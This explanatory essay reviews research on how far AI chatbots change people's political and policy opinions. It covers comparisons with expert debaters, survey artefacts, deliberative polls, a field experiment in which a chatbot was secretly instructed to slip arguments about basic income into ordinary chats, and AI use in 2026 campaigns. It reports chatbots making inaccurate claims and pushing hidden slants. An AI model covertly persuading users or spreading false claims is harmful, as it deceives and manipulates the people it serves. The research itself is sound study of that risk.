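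About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. As with the policy arguments, facts seem to have mattered, since the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Arguments about policy also worked better than arguments about a candidate's personality. In all three countries, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right, even though the researchers had told them to rely on facts. Voters who were equally open to evidence could therefore have received evidence of different quality, depending on which candidate their chatbot supported.

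### AI against debaters and canvassers

Both of these studies compared a persuasive chatbot with no persuasion, so a skilled person might have done just as well. To find out, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI.

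The human persuaders were paid, and the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could each earn a bonus of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the ten policy issues and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The professional canvassers had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

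| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching didn't reliably make them more persuasive. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 afterwards.

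The AI lost its lead when the researchers made its replies shorter and slower. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval of about 1.7 either way). The number of factual claims it made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. The researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. But the result suggests that AI's advantage comes from how much it can say rather than from special insight into people's minds.

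Participants were poor judges of whether their partner's claims were true. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners have time to question each point when a debater can make only a handful, but few people could question 37 claims in 15 minutes.

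Some people switched sides on an issue. Among those who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Some of those who switched may have moved only from just below the midpoint to just above it.

In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, in most cases about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Many participants had probably heard the other side in daily life by then, so this is partly a test of how opinions formed after hearing one side hold up against opposition. The test is rough because nobody recorded what participants had heard, and some may have forgotten the AI's arguments.

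### Real donations

To test behaviour, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 of the 6,923 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked to Claude Opus 4.6, a canvasser or, in the control group, an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

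Compared with the control group, people gave about 21p more after talking to Claude and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The difference between Claude and the canvasser was 14.7p (11.3p to 18.1p). Claude persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

These people gave up real money, so the effect went beyond their answers on a scale. The sum was small, though, and came from a bonus they had just received. When they were offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation still had a detectable effect.

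The result is also weak evidence about opinions on policy, because nobody in this experiment had to give up money for a political view they had just adopted. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. A version of the donation experiment could test this directly by letting people who had just been persuaded to support a policy choose whether to give their bonus to a group campaigning for it or one campaigning against it.

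### Why earlier studies found no advantage for AI

The results against debaters and canvassers seem to conflict with *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025). It combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that, on average, AI persuaded people about as well as humans did. The average difference was 0.02 SD in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

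The results behind that average differ a lot, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. They tried to explain it by the AI model, the topic, and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors made a clear difference by itself. Together they accounted for most of the variation, but with only 12 results, a statistical model with that many factors could fit well by chance.

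The date and design of the studies probably explain much of the conflict. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, so they covered models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of their 12 results came from single messages. An AI that writes one short message can't use its speed to make many claims. The slowed-down AI in the newer experiments had the same limitation, and it also only matched skilled humans.

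Studies disagree on whether a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The much larger *Science* experiments found an advantage for conversation, but not at the follow-up a month later.

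### Do people argue back?

One possible reason for an AI's success is the amount of information it supplies. Another is that people may respond differently to an AI than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of studies by Tomaino and S. Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

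People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in trying to persuade it. His account doesn't give the size of either effect.

Arguing back matters because it makes people look for what they already know against a claim. People who don't argue back can adopt a new position without comparing it with their reasons for the old one. Suppose a woman exercises in the evening because it helps her sleep. She will probably mention this if she thinks she is talking with a person, and her partner will have to respond to it, but if she thinks her partner is an AI, she may just read its case for mornings and agree. That night she remembers her reason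 for exercising in the evening and drops her new opinion because of an objection she could have raised during the conversation.

People who don't argue back in a chat log may still have considered the other side. People often argue to defend themselves, and someone who feels no need to win may listen more fairly. People may also think of objections without typing them. Researchers could ask everyone to write down their best objection before giving a final opinion. If this eliminated the difference between people who believed they were talking to an AI and those who believed they were talking to a person, missing counterarguments would be the likely explanation.

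Other experiments haven't found that an AI label makes people easier to persuade. In the studies of conspiracy theories, Boissin and colleagues found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an AI and a supposed expert, and in the study of health-related theories the AI label seemed to make persuasion harder. The results may differ because Tomaino compared the AI with an ordinary participant, whereas people might see as little point in arguing with an expert as with an AI. The subject may matter too, since few people mind losing an argument about when to exercise, and someone who suspects a cover-up has more reason to distrust a machine.

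The same process might have contributed to AI's lead over the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants who their partner was, but a partner that writes 300 words in a second is easy to identify as an AI. Slowing the AI down made it seem less informative and 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. People may have argued with it more as a result.

Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to evaluate its claims. Psychologists have found that opinions formed with less evaluation tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect kept 14% of its original size, compared with 5% for the human persuaders' effect. This is mild evidence against the idea that people evaluated the AI's claims less, though both percentages are too uncertain for a firm comparison.

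### How an opinion can move while values stay the same

Suppose a voter judges a proposal for lower speed limits by its effects on road safety and journey times. Safety matters three times as much to them, so they weight it 3 and journey times 1. They expect the limits to improve safety by 1 unit and worsen journey times by 4. Their overall judgement is (3 × 1) − (1 × 4) = −1, so they oppose the proposal.

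A chatbot then convinces them that the limits would prevent twice as many accidents as they had thought. The sum becomes (3 × 2) − (1 × 4) = +2, so they now support the proposal, though they care about safety exactly as much as before. The chatbot could also have won them over by persuading them to care more about safety. Raising that weight from 3 to 5 gives (5 × 1) − (1 × 4) = +1. People don't do these sums in their heads, but as with the plan to clear the forest, the voter's rating alone wouldn't show whether a belief or a value had changed.

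In these experiments, the models more likely changed people's views by changing their beliefs than by changing their values. Models persuaded best when they concentrated on facts, and they did worse when the researchers removed the facts. Even moral reframing appeals to values people already hold. None of the eight strategies in the *Science* experiments called for changing what people care about, so the results don't show whether a model could do so if instructed to.

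When researchers test whether a change in view spreads to other policies, they could distinguish the two kinds of change by asking about a policy that involves the same value but not the same facts. A voter who has come to care more about safety should also become more favourable to stricter drink-driving laws, but one who has only learned something about speed limits should not.

If a voter's belief has changed but their values haven't, their new opinion depends on that belief. A voter who finds out that the chatbot made up the accident figure should then go back to opposing the limits.

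### Disclosure, opposing arguments and endorsement

The follow-ups provide some indirect evidence on disclosure. Lin and colleagues fully debriefed everyone after the conversation, and the 2025 preprint of Hackenburg and colleagues' *Science* paper describes a debriefing at the end of each session. The changes in opinion that remained a month later had therefore survived whatever participants learned about the study. But because everyone was debriefed, we don't know how much of the decline the debriefing caused.

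None of these studies had participants hear the best case for the other side before giving a final rating. Lin and colleagues could easily have added this step, since they had already built chatbots for both candidates. Voters in a real campaign hear from both sides, and a 10-point shift after one conversation might largely disappear after a second one arguing the other side.

Participants in the *Science* experiments explained in writing why their opinion had changed. This is close to asking whether they endorsed the change, but people can explain a change without approving of it, and participants wrote these explanations minutes after hearing one side.

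## What else a measured shift could be

Someone who gives a different rating after using an AI may not have changed their opinion. They may be telling the researchers what they think the researchers want to hear, or they may never have had an opinion on the subject. A shift that seems to last may partly reflect who answered the second survey. People also sometimes adopt an opinion just because they believe it was already theirs. Survey researchers and psychologists studied all four possibilities long before chatbots, and their results help show which AI experiments are most open to doubt.

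### Answers meant to please the researcher

A demand effect occurs when participants guess what a study is for and give the answers they think the researchers want. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested for it by telling participants the hypothesis. They repeated five well-known political experiments with more than 12,000 online respondents. In one, people chose between articles from news outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Beforehand, the researchers told some of them that they expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party, and told others that they expected the opposite. Neither message made people's choices fit the stated hypothesis better, and the other experiments gave similar results.

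Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect in one experiment by 14 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on people recruited by a commercial survey company. The researchers' most pessimistic estimate was that demand would raise a typical effect from about 18 points to 21, which matters only for studies of very small effects.

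These respondents may not have been paying attention, an explanation discussed in *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Mummolo and Peterson's data give this some support, since many people couldn't identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. Someone who has spent nine minutes typing replies to a chatbot almost certainly knows what it was arguing for, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

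Other evidence is mixed. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) told some of their 2,254 participants the hypothesis and found no change in behaviour, moral judgements or attitudes towards groups. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) put strong pressure on participants and still couldn't eliminate or reverse the effects they were testing. But *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, which covers 52 studies, found that explicit cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 on a scale similar to standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). The effects varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.46 to 0.89.

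An average effect of 0.21 from participants trying to please researchers is about as large as the whole shift in opinion in the social media writing experiment. But participants can only do this if they know which answer the researchers want, and most of the writers in that experiment didn't notice the assistant's slant. The experiment on standardized testing also hid its main question among distractor questions. The wish to please researchers therefore probably explains little of the shift in the writing studies.

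This possibility is more serious for dialogues, where the AI's aim is usually obvious. Most of these studies also ask the same question twice within minutes. An influential 2021 paper concluded that asking twice does little harm, but *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* points out that this conclusion is based on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers.

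*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people were given the same chatbot with different disclosures. People who were told that the chatbot was meant to persuade them were persuaded less, much as with Orchinik and Rand's warning. If people were changing their answers to please the researchers, this disclosure should have increased the effect. The result is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people may take a warning as a hint that they are supposed to resist.

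Many dialogue studies use a placebo chat, in which the control group talks to an AI about something unrelated. This accounts for any effect of just having a conversation, but it doesn't hide the study's aim from the people being persuaded. Follow-up surveys help more with that problem, since someone answering a new survey two months later has less reason to remember what the researchers wanted. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), another study of AI dialogues, treats its immediate effects as upper limits on lasting change, because most had weakened by the second survey.

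Behavioural measures also help, because people have less reason to please a researcher when it costs them money, as it did in the experiment on donations to Save the Children. But these measures can't confirm a change in attitude by themselves. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to change their behaviour.

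### Opinions made up on the spot

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same survey questions two years apart. As Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell explain in *Considered Opinions*, the pattern was roughly as if a small share of people always gave the same answer and a much larger share answered at random. Converse called these random answers "non-attitudes". John Zaller later argued that people put together a survey answer from whatever considerations come to mind when asked.

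Random answers average out, so they can't create a difference between randomly assigned groups. But someone with no opinion will probably lean towards whatever they have just read. Suppose 20% of people have a settled opinion on a policy, evenly divided for and against, and the other 80% answer as if tossing a coin. Overall, half will say yes. If a slanted assistant raises the undecided people's chance of saying yes from 50% to 60%, the total rises to 58%, although nobody with a settled opinion has changed their mind. The rise in the social media experiment was only slightly larger.

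Few people's opinions are quite this empty. Some researchers thought Converse's questions had measured real opinions badly. Luskin and colleagues reject that explanation because people know so little about politics, but they think people more often have opinions based on a little thought than no opinion at all. In a Swedish study described below, only 12% to 17% of ordinary answers had switched sides a week later, whereas random answers would have switched about half the time. The participants were mostly students, and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

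Researchers can check how firm opinions are by recording them weeks before the experiment. Williams-Ceci and colleagues did this in their writing experiment on four political topics, and Velez and colleagues also recorded people's positions before exposing them to a slanted chatbot. In the writing experiment, the control group's average didn't shift, but individuals could still have switched in both directions. Studies would be more informative if they reported how closely each person's two answers matched, and whether the assistant had less effect on people who were confident in their opinions.

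This problem is serious for the policy dialogues, because many of the 707 positions were probably new to the people who rated them. The conspiracy studies are less affected, because participants had to name a theory they believed and explain why.

### People who don't come back

Follow-ups also have a weakness. Suppose 100 people each move 10 points after talking to a chatbot, while the control group doesn't move. A month later, 50 have kept the whole shift and 50 have returned to their original opinion. The true average shift is now 5 points, so half of the original effect has persisted.

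Suppose 45 of the people who kept the shift answer the follow-up, but only 25 of those who relapsed do, perhaps because they feel foolish about having changed their minds. The average among the 70 who answer is (45 × 10 + 25 × 0) ÷ 70 = 6.4 points, and the researchers report persistence of 64%. They wouldn't find the problem by comparing the initial shifts of those who answered and those who didn't, because everyone moved by 10 points at first.

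The best safeguard is to lose few participants, but researchers can also assume the worst about those they lose. If they count all 30 missing people as having returned to their original views, the average shift is 450 ÷ 100 = 4.5 points, slightly below the true average. Costello and colleagues did a similar calculation for their conspiracy dialogues, and most of the effect remained. In the policy dialogues, dropout of this kind would mean that even less of the effect lasted than the researchers reported. The problem doesn't arise in the writing experiments, but only because they had no follow-up.

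### Defending an answer one never gave

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photo of the other face as if they had chosen it. Many didn't notice and went on to explain why they preferred it. The researchers called this choice blindness. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed people's answers to moral questions, and participants accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own.

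In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people go on to adopt answers they did not give. They ran two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, at Lund University in Sweden. Each person used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals, such as having the state take over the running of schools. The researcher then went through four of the answers with them, after the tablet had secretly moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong.

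Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. They rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and returned to do so once more after a week. The tablet randomly selected which answers to alter, so the unaltered ones serve as a control.

| Experiment | Shift towards the false answer after a few minutes (points out of 100) | Shift a week later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.8 | 4.6 |
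| Second | 12.1 | 7.3 |

These averages include the answers that people corrected, which hardly moved. Of the answers they accepted, 41% in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side from the person's original opinion a week later.

Half of the participants also had to give reasons for each answer they saw. When they accepted a false answer, they moved about 10 points further than people who had only confirmed it. This fits the theory of biased scanning, but those who gave reasons also corrected slightly more of the false answers, so the ones they accepted may have concerned opinions they held more weakly. Across all the altered answers, giving reasons made no statistically significant difference.

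These participants received no argument or evidence for the other side, yet they moved as far as many people do after talking to a chatbot about policy, and part of the shift lasted a week. A 10-point shift is therefore not a sign that someone has heard good reasons. Researchers also can't rely on participants' explanations of why they changed their minds, since people can explain opinions they never had.

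The writing experiments come closest to this situation, because writers may take the assistant's sentences as a record of their own opinion. People were more likely to catch a false answer when they had been confident of the original, so the problem is worse for weakly held opinions. A baseline taken weeks earlier records what the person actually thought, but only the experiment on four political topics had one.

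### Deliberative polls

These results can be compared with those of deliberative polling, a method designed to produce considered opinions. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced information, bring them together to discuss it, and survey them again. The first deliberative poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain met to discuss crime. According to Luskin and colleagues, participants received a briefing booklet with arguments for and against the main proposals. Over a weekend, they spent about ten and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators and in sessions where they questioned experts and politicians from three parties.

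*How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (Hough and Park, 2002) reports on an event whose participants arrived wanting tougher sentences and left less supportive of prison and heavier sentences, though their views did not shift on every question. The event had no randomly assigned control group, and only about a third of the 869 people interviewed beforehand took part.

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes a later US event that had a control group of 844 people. In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend to discuss 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Republicans and Democrats had been strongly divided on 26 of the proposals, and moved closer together on 20 of them.

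Most of the change didn't last. On a scale from 0 for the most liberal position to 10 for the most conservative, participants' average score on immigration fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend. Ten months later it was back to 4.01, so about 29% of the shift remained. When participants were compared with the control group, the long-term effects on policy opinions seemed to disappear. Participants still voted differently from the control group a year later, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement.

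On a 100-point scale, the shift on immigration would be about 12 points, similar to the effect of a nine-minute chat with a persuasive AI. The opinions people formed over that weekend were far better considered than most, and they still faded. Fishkin and colleagues don't think the fading makes those opinions worthless as judgements, since people forget details and return to their usual friends and news sources. Fading is therefore weaker evidence against the AI dialogues than it might seem.

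### Door-to-door conversations

Some short conversations have had much more lasting effects. Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied 56 canvassers who went door to door in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked them to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences.

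The researchers had recruited voters through an apparently unrelated online survey, then randomly assigned them to this conversation or one about recycling. Of these voters, 501 answered the door and began one of the two conversations. The follow-up surveys included dozens of unrelated questions, and the researchers found no sign that participants had connected the surveys with the canvassers. The conversation made people's feelings towards transgender people about 10 points warmer, and the increase in acceptance was still detectable three months later. By then, 385 of the 501 were still answering the surveys. Even if the conversation had no lasting effect on those who had stopped answering, a 10-point effect among the rest would average about 7.7 points across all 501.

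Six weeks after the conversations, Broockman and Kalla showed both groups an advertisement attacking laws that protect transgender people from discrimination. Support for such a law fell in both groups, but people who had talked about transgender people remained 0.40 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Three months after the conversations, the difference was 0.30. Both results were only just statistically significant on a one-sided test, and an attack advertisement is not the strongest argument the other side could make. Still, the experiment directly tested whether a changed view survives opposition, and the AI dialogues did not.

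### What a one-sided dialogue lacks

In most of the AI experiments, researchers decided in advance which way to push people. The Dallas organisers let an advisory committee whose members held different political views check the briefing materials, and participants moved to the left on immigration but to the right on the economy. This kind of balance makes it harder for participants to please the researchers, because they can't easily tell which answer is wanted, and it leaves less room for cherry-picking.

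Over days or weeks, people can do things that they can't do in a nine-minute chat. In the weeks before the Manchester event, many participants followed the news about crime more closely and discussed it with family and friends. They could also think about an argument overnight and ask an expert about it the next day.

Opponents raise objections that a person wouldn't think of alone. A chatbot arguing for a tax will answer the objections its user raises, but nothing in its task calls for mentioning a better one. In Dallas, someone else in the group or on the panel would probably have raised it. Deliberation also influences people, since groups can pressure members to agree, but that influence comes from more than one side.

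### Which doubts are still serious?

The main worry about the writing studies is that people had weak opinions and then inferred their views from the finished text. Even the experiment that recorded opinions weeks beforehand doesn't show how firm those opinions were. Asking participants again a week later, without their text in front of them, would help a good deal.

These doubts apply least to the conspiracy dialogues, because participants already held real beliefs, most of the effect lasted two months, and few people dropped out.

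The policy dialogues are harder to interpret because roughly 60% of the shift had disappeared a month later. The part that disappeared could have been an attempt to please the researchers, a first opinion that didn't last, or a real change that people reversed after hearing the other side. Wanting to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the part that remained.

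## Field studies and records of ordinary use

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to write about a topic or discuss it with a chatbot, so almost everyone in the treatment groups encountered the AI's case. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a trip may never encounter an argument about public policy. The company running the chatbot could insert one, but users might notice. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began making claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues cite this episode as a blatant example, and they designed their eight-week field experiment to test what a subtler attempt would achieve.

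### Covert arguments about basic income

The researchers emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a custom-built chatbot with web search, file uploads and a phone app. It ran on the language models DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After people had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

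In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view on universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, one of these groups (632 people) had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view on UBI, while the control group (1,106 people) chatted about autumn.

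The chatbot had a hidden instruction to add one or two sentences about universal basic income (UBI) only when a conversation touched on something like jobs, money or taxes, and at most once per conversation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it relates to many everyday subjects. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

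| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views on UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying every adult $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (SD) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI, per conversation that raised it (words) | 54 | 212 |

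The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert arguments. The covert effect was only just statistically significant, on a one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance. The group also answered one question about UBI in each of seven weekly surveys. These surveys showed no detectable effect, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, and the estimates did not clearly grow over time.

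Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter a mention of UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and suggested conversation topics, which gave the chatbot more chances to mention UBI. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention. The chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of that group's conversations.

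Some people did notice something, but the researchers didn't count how many. They asked everyone how much they agreed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the covert group's average answer was 0.13 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale. That difference could come from one person in 15 moving up by two points or from many people moving slightly. The covert group also found the chatbot a little more biased and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not detectably fall.

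### Why the covert effect was so small

One obvious explanation is that 40% of the group never encountered the topic of UBI. If the hidden instruction had no effect on these people, the average effect of 0.034 SD came from the other 60%, and the effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.057 SD. That assumption seems reasonable, although the instruction could have influenced the chatbot's replies about jobs or taxes even when they didn't mention UBI.

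Velez and colleagues make a similar adjustment but count only conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, because it sometimes hedged when it mentioned UBI. The instruction raised the share of people with at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points, which gives an estimate of 0.068 SD (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136). This assumes that the hedged mentions had no effect. On either calculation, the effect on people who encountered the topic is less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation.

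Timing may explain another part of the gap. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to argue for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Among them, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 SD after the adjustment for exposure. People who happened to discuss money or work that day may differ from the rest, and the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the main results. If these estimates are right, exposure and timing each account for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about two and a half.

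The arguments were short, which probably explains much of the remaining difference. People who encountered an argument for the assigned side did so in about 2.7 conversations on average. At 54 words each, those arguments total roughly 150 words about UBI, spread over as much as eight weeks and usually read while the person was trying to do something else. In the overt conversation, people could raise objections and the chatbot could answer them. Some may also have changed their answers to please the researchers, since the chat's purpose was obvious and they answered the same questions just before and after it.

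Resistance to the arguments seems a poor explanation for the small shifts in the covert group, because people from the same population moved readily when a chatbot argued with them in a full, overt conversation. There, supporters of UBI moved more (0.42 SD) than opponents (0.22 SD). In the covert group, where the chatbot had few chances to make its case, supporters moved less (0.022 SD) than opponents (0.057 SD), probably because the chatbot had more difficulty working in arguments against UBI and often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

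One result is weaker evidence against this account than it seems. The researchers replayed people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide. The third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. But even if the effect had risen in exact proportion to the number of conversations, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which was too small for the test to detect.

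### When the topic was guaranteed to come up

In a side experiment during the first four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned the 4,423 people then enrolled to one of two hidden instructions for the chatbot, which applied only when social media came up. One was to argue that social media benefits mental health and not to volunteer any harms. The other was to give a balanced account. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, so the experiment didn't depend on the topic coming up naturally.

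The slanted instruction shifted views by 0.168 SD relative to the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about UBI. A hidden slant can therefore change people's views when they spend a whole conversation on the subject. The comparison group had read about both harms and benefits, so the difference measures the effect of leaving out one side.

The difference had fallen to 0.101 SD three weeks later. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for several more weeks, and after nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. Velez and colleagues did not preregister this experiment.

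The change was mostly in beliefs about the evidence. People who had talked to the slanted chatbot agreed less that heavy use harms young people's mental health and that scientists consider social media harmful. But their support for banning under-16s from social media did not detectably change, though it would probably have fallen if the new beliefs had affected related opinions. They may have had other reasons for wanting a ban, such as bullying or lost sleep.

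### What the field experiment leaves open

Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer opinions. They also point out that a determined company could do more than they did, either by training a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph of instructions, or by raising a topic more often and accepting that more users would notice. Their participants had used the chatbot for only a few weeks and knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information.

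The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the eight-week study ended but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If it faded as quickly as the shifts in the earlier policy dialogues, it would have been about 0.14 SD after a month, still four times the covert effect when the study ended.

The most important limit of this evidence on considered views is that most people were using the chatbot for other things, not to work out what they thought about UBI, let alone what they cared about. The chatbot therefore had to find a way to bring UBI up. By contrast, a person who asks for help in thinking something through has already raised the subject, wants to hear about it at length and may not have made up their mind.

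### AI in the 2026 midterm campaigns

Political campaigns also struggle to get people's attention, and they can't pay voters to have ten conversations a week. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has not carried over to politics. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Tadepalli would have expected Republicans to beat their polls.

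He also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report on them, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far such campaigns spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The evidence from text messages bears more directly on the dialogue experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations with voters in a day, recording their concerns and sometimes trying to change their minds. According to Tadepalli, citing CBS News, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

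In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of the vendor Vector Political gave higher figures. He said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that his firm had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 messages. Vendors have a reason to make their product look effective, but even by his figures, the great majority of people don't reply.

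Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% reply, and 15% of those who reply have a long conversation. If each of those 255 people moves 10 points on a 100-point scale, as in a typical policy dialogue, the average shift among everyone texted is less than 0.03 points. At the top of the vendor's range, where 10% reply and 20% of those continue, the average shift would be 0.2 points.

#### Objections to the case for scarcity

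The election results are weak evidence either way. The polls would already have counted anyone the advertisements had persuaded by then, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Most of the money went on AI-made advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. The first reports on influence operations date from 2024, when models were much weaker.

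AI persuasion could be worth the money for a campaign even if most people never reply. Simon agrees that attention is the main obstacle, but cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The estimate accounts for the cost of reaching people. In a very close race, a shift as small as the one in the field experiment might also matter.

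People bring political questions to chatbots on their own. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, roughly the same share as home furnishing. In eight states that held primaries in May, the share rose by about 20% compared with states that voted later. Nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. An explanation can still be one-sided, so the low rate of advice doesn't rule out influence.

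Other estimates vary with the definition of politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic data from one week in September 2026, when elections and voting made up 0.51% of US conversations with Claude, but politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots per week. A public relations firm aligned with the Democrats commissioned the estimate from an AI-marketing company, and both may benefit if campaigns believe chatbots matter.

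It isn't clear whether people who ask chatbots about politics are easier to influence. They may ask because they are unsure, for example about a county council election they have read nothing about. Velez and colleagues suggest instead that people who discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. Both may be true, depending on the question, since a committed partisan can still know nothing about the candidates for county council.

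### When people ask for a judgement

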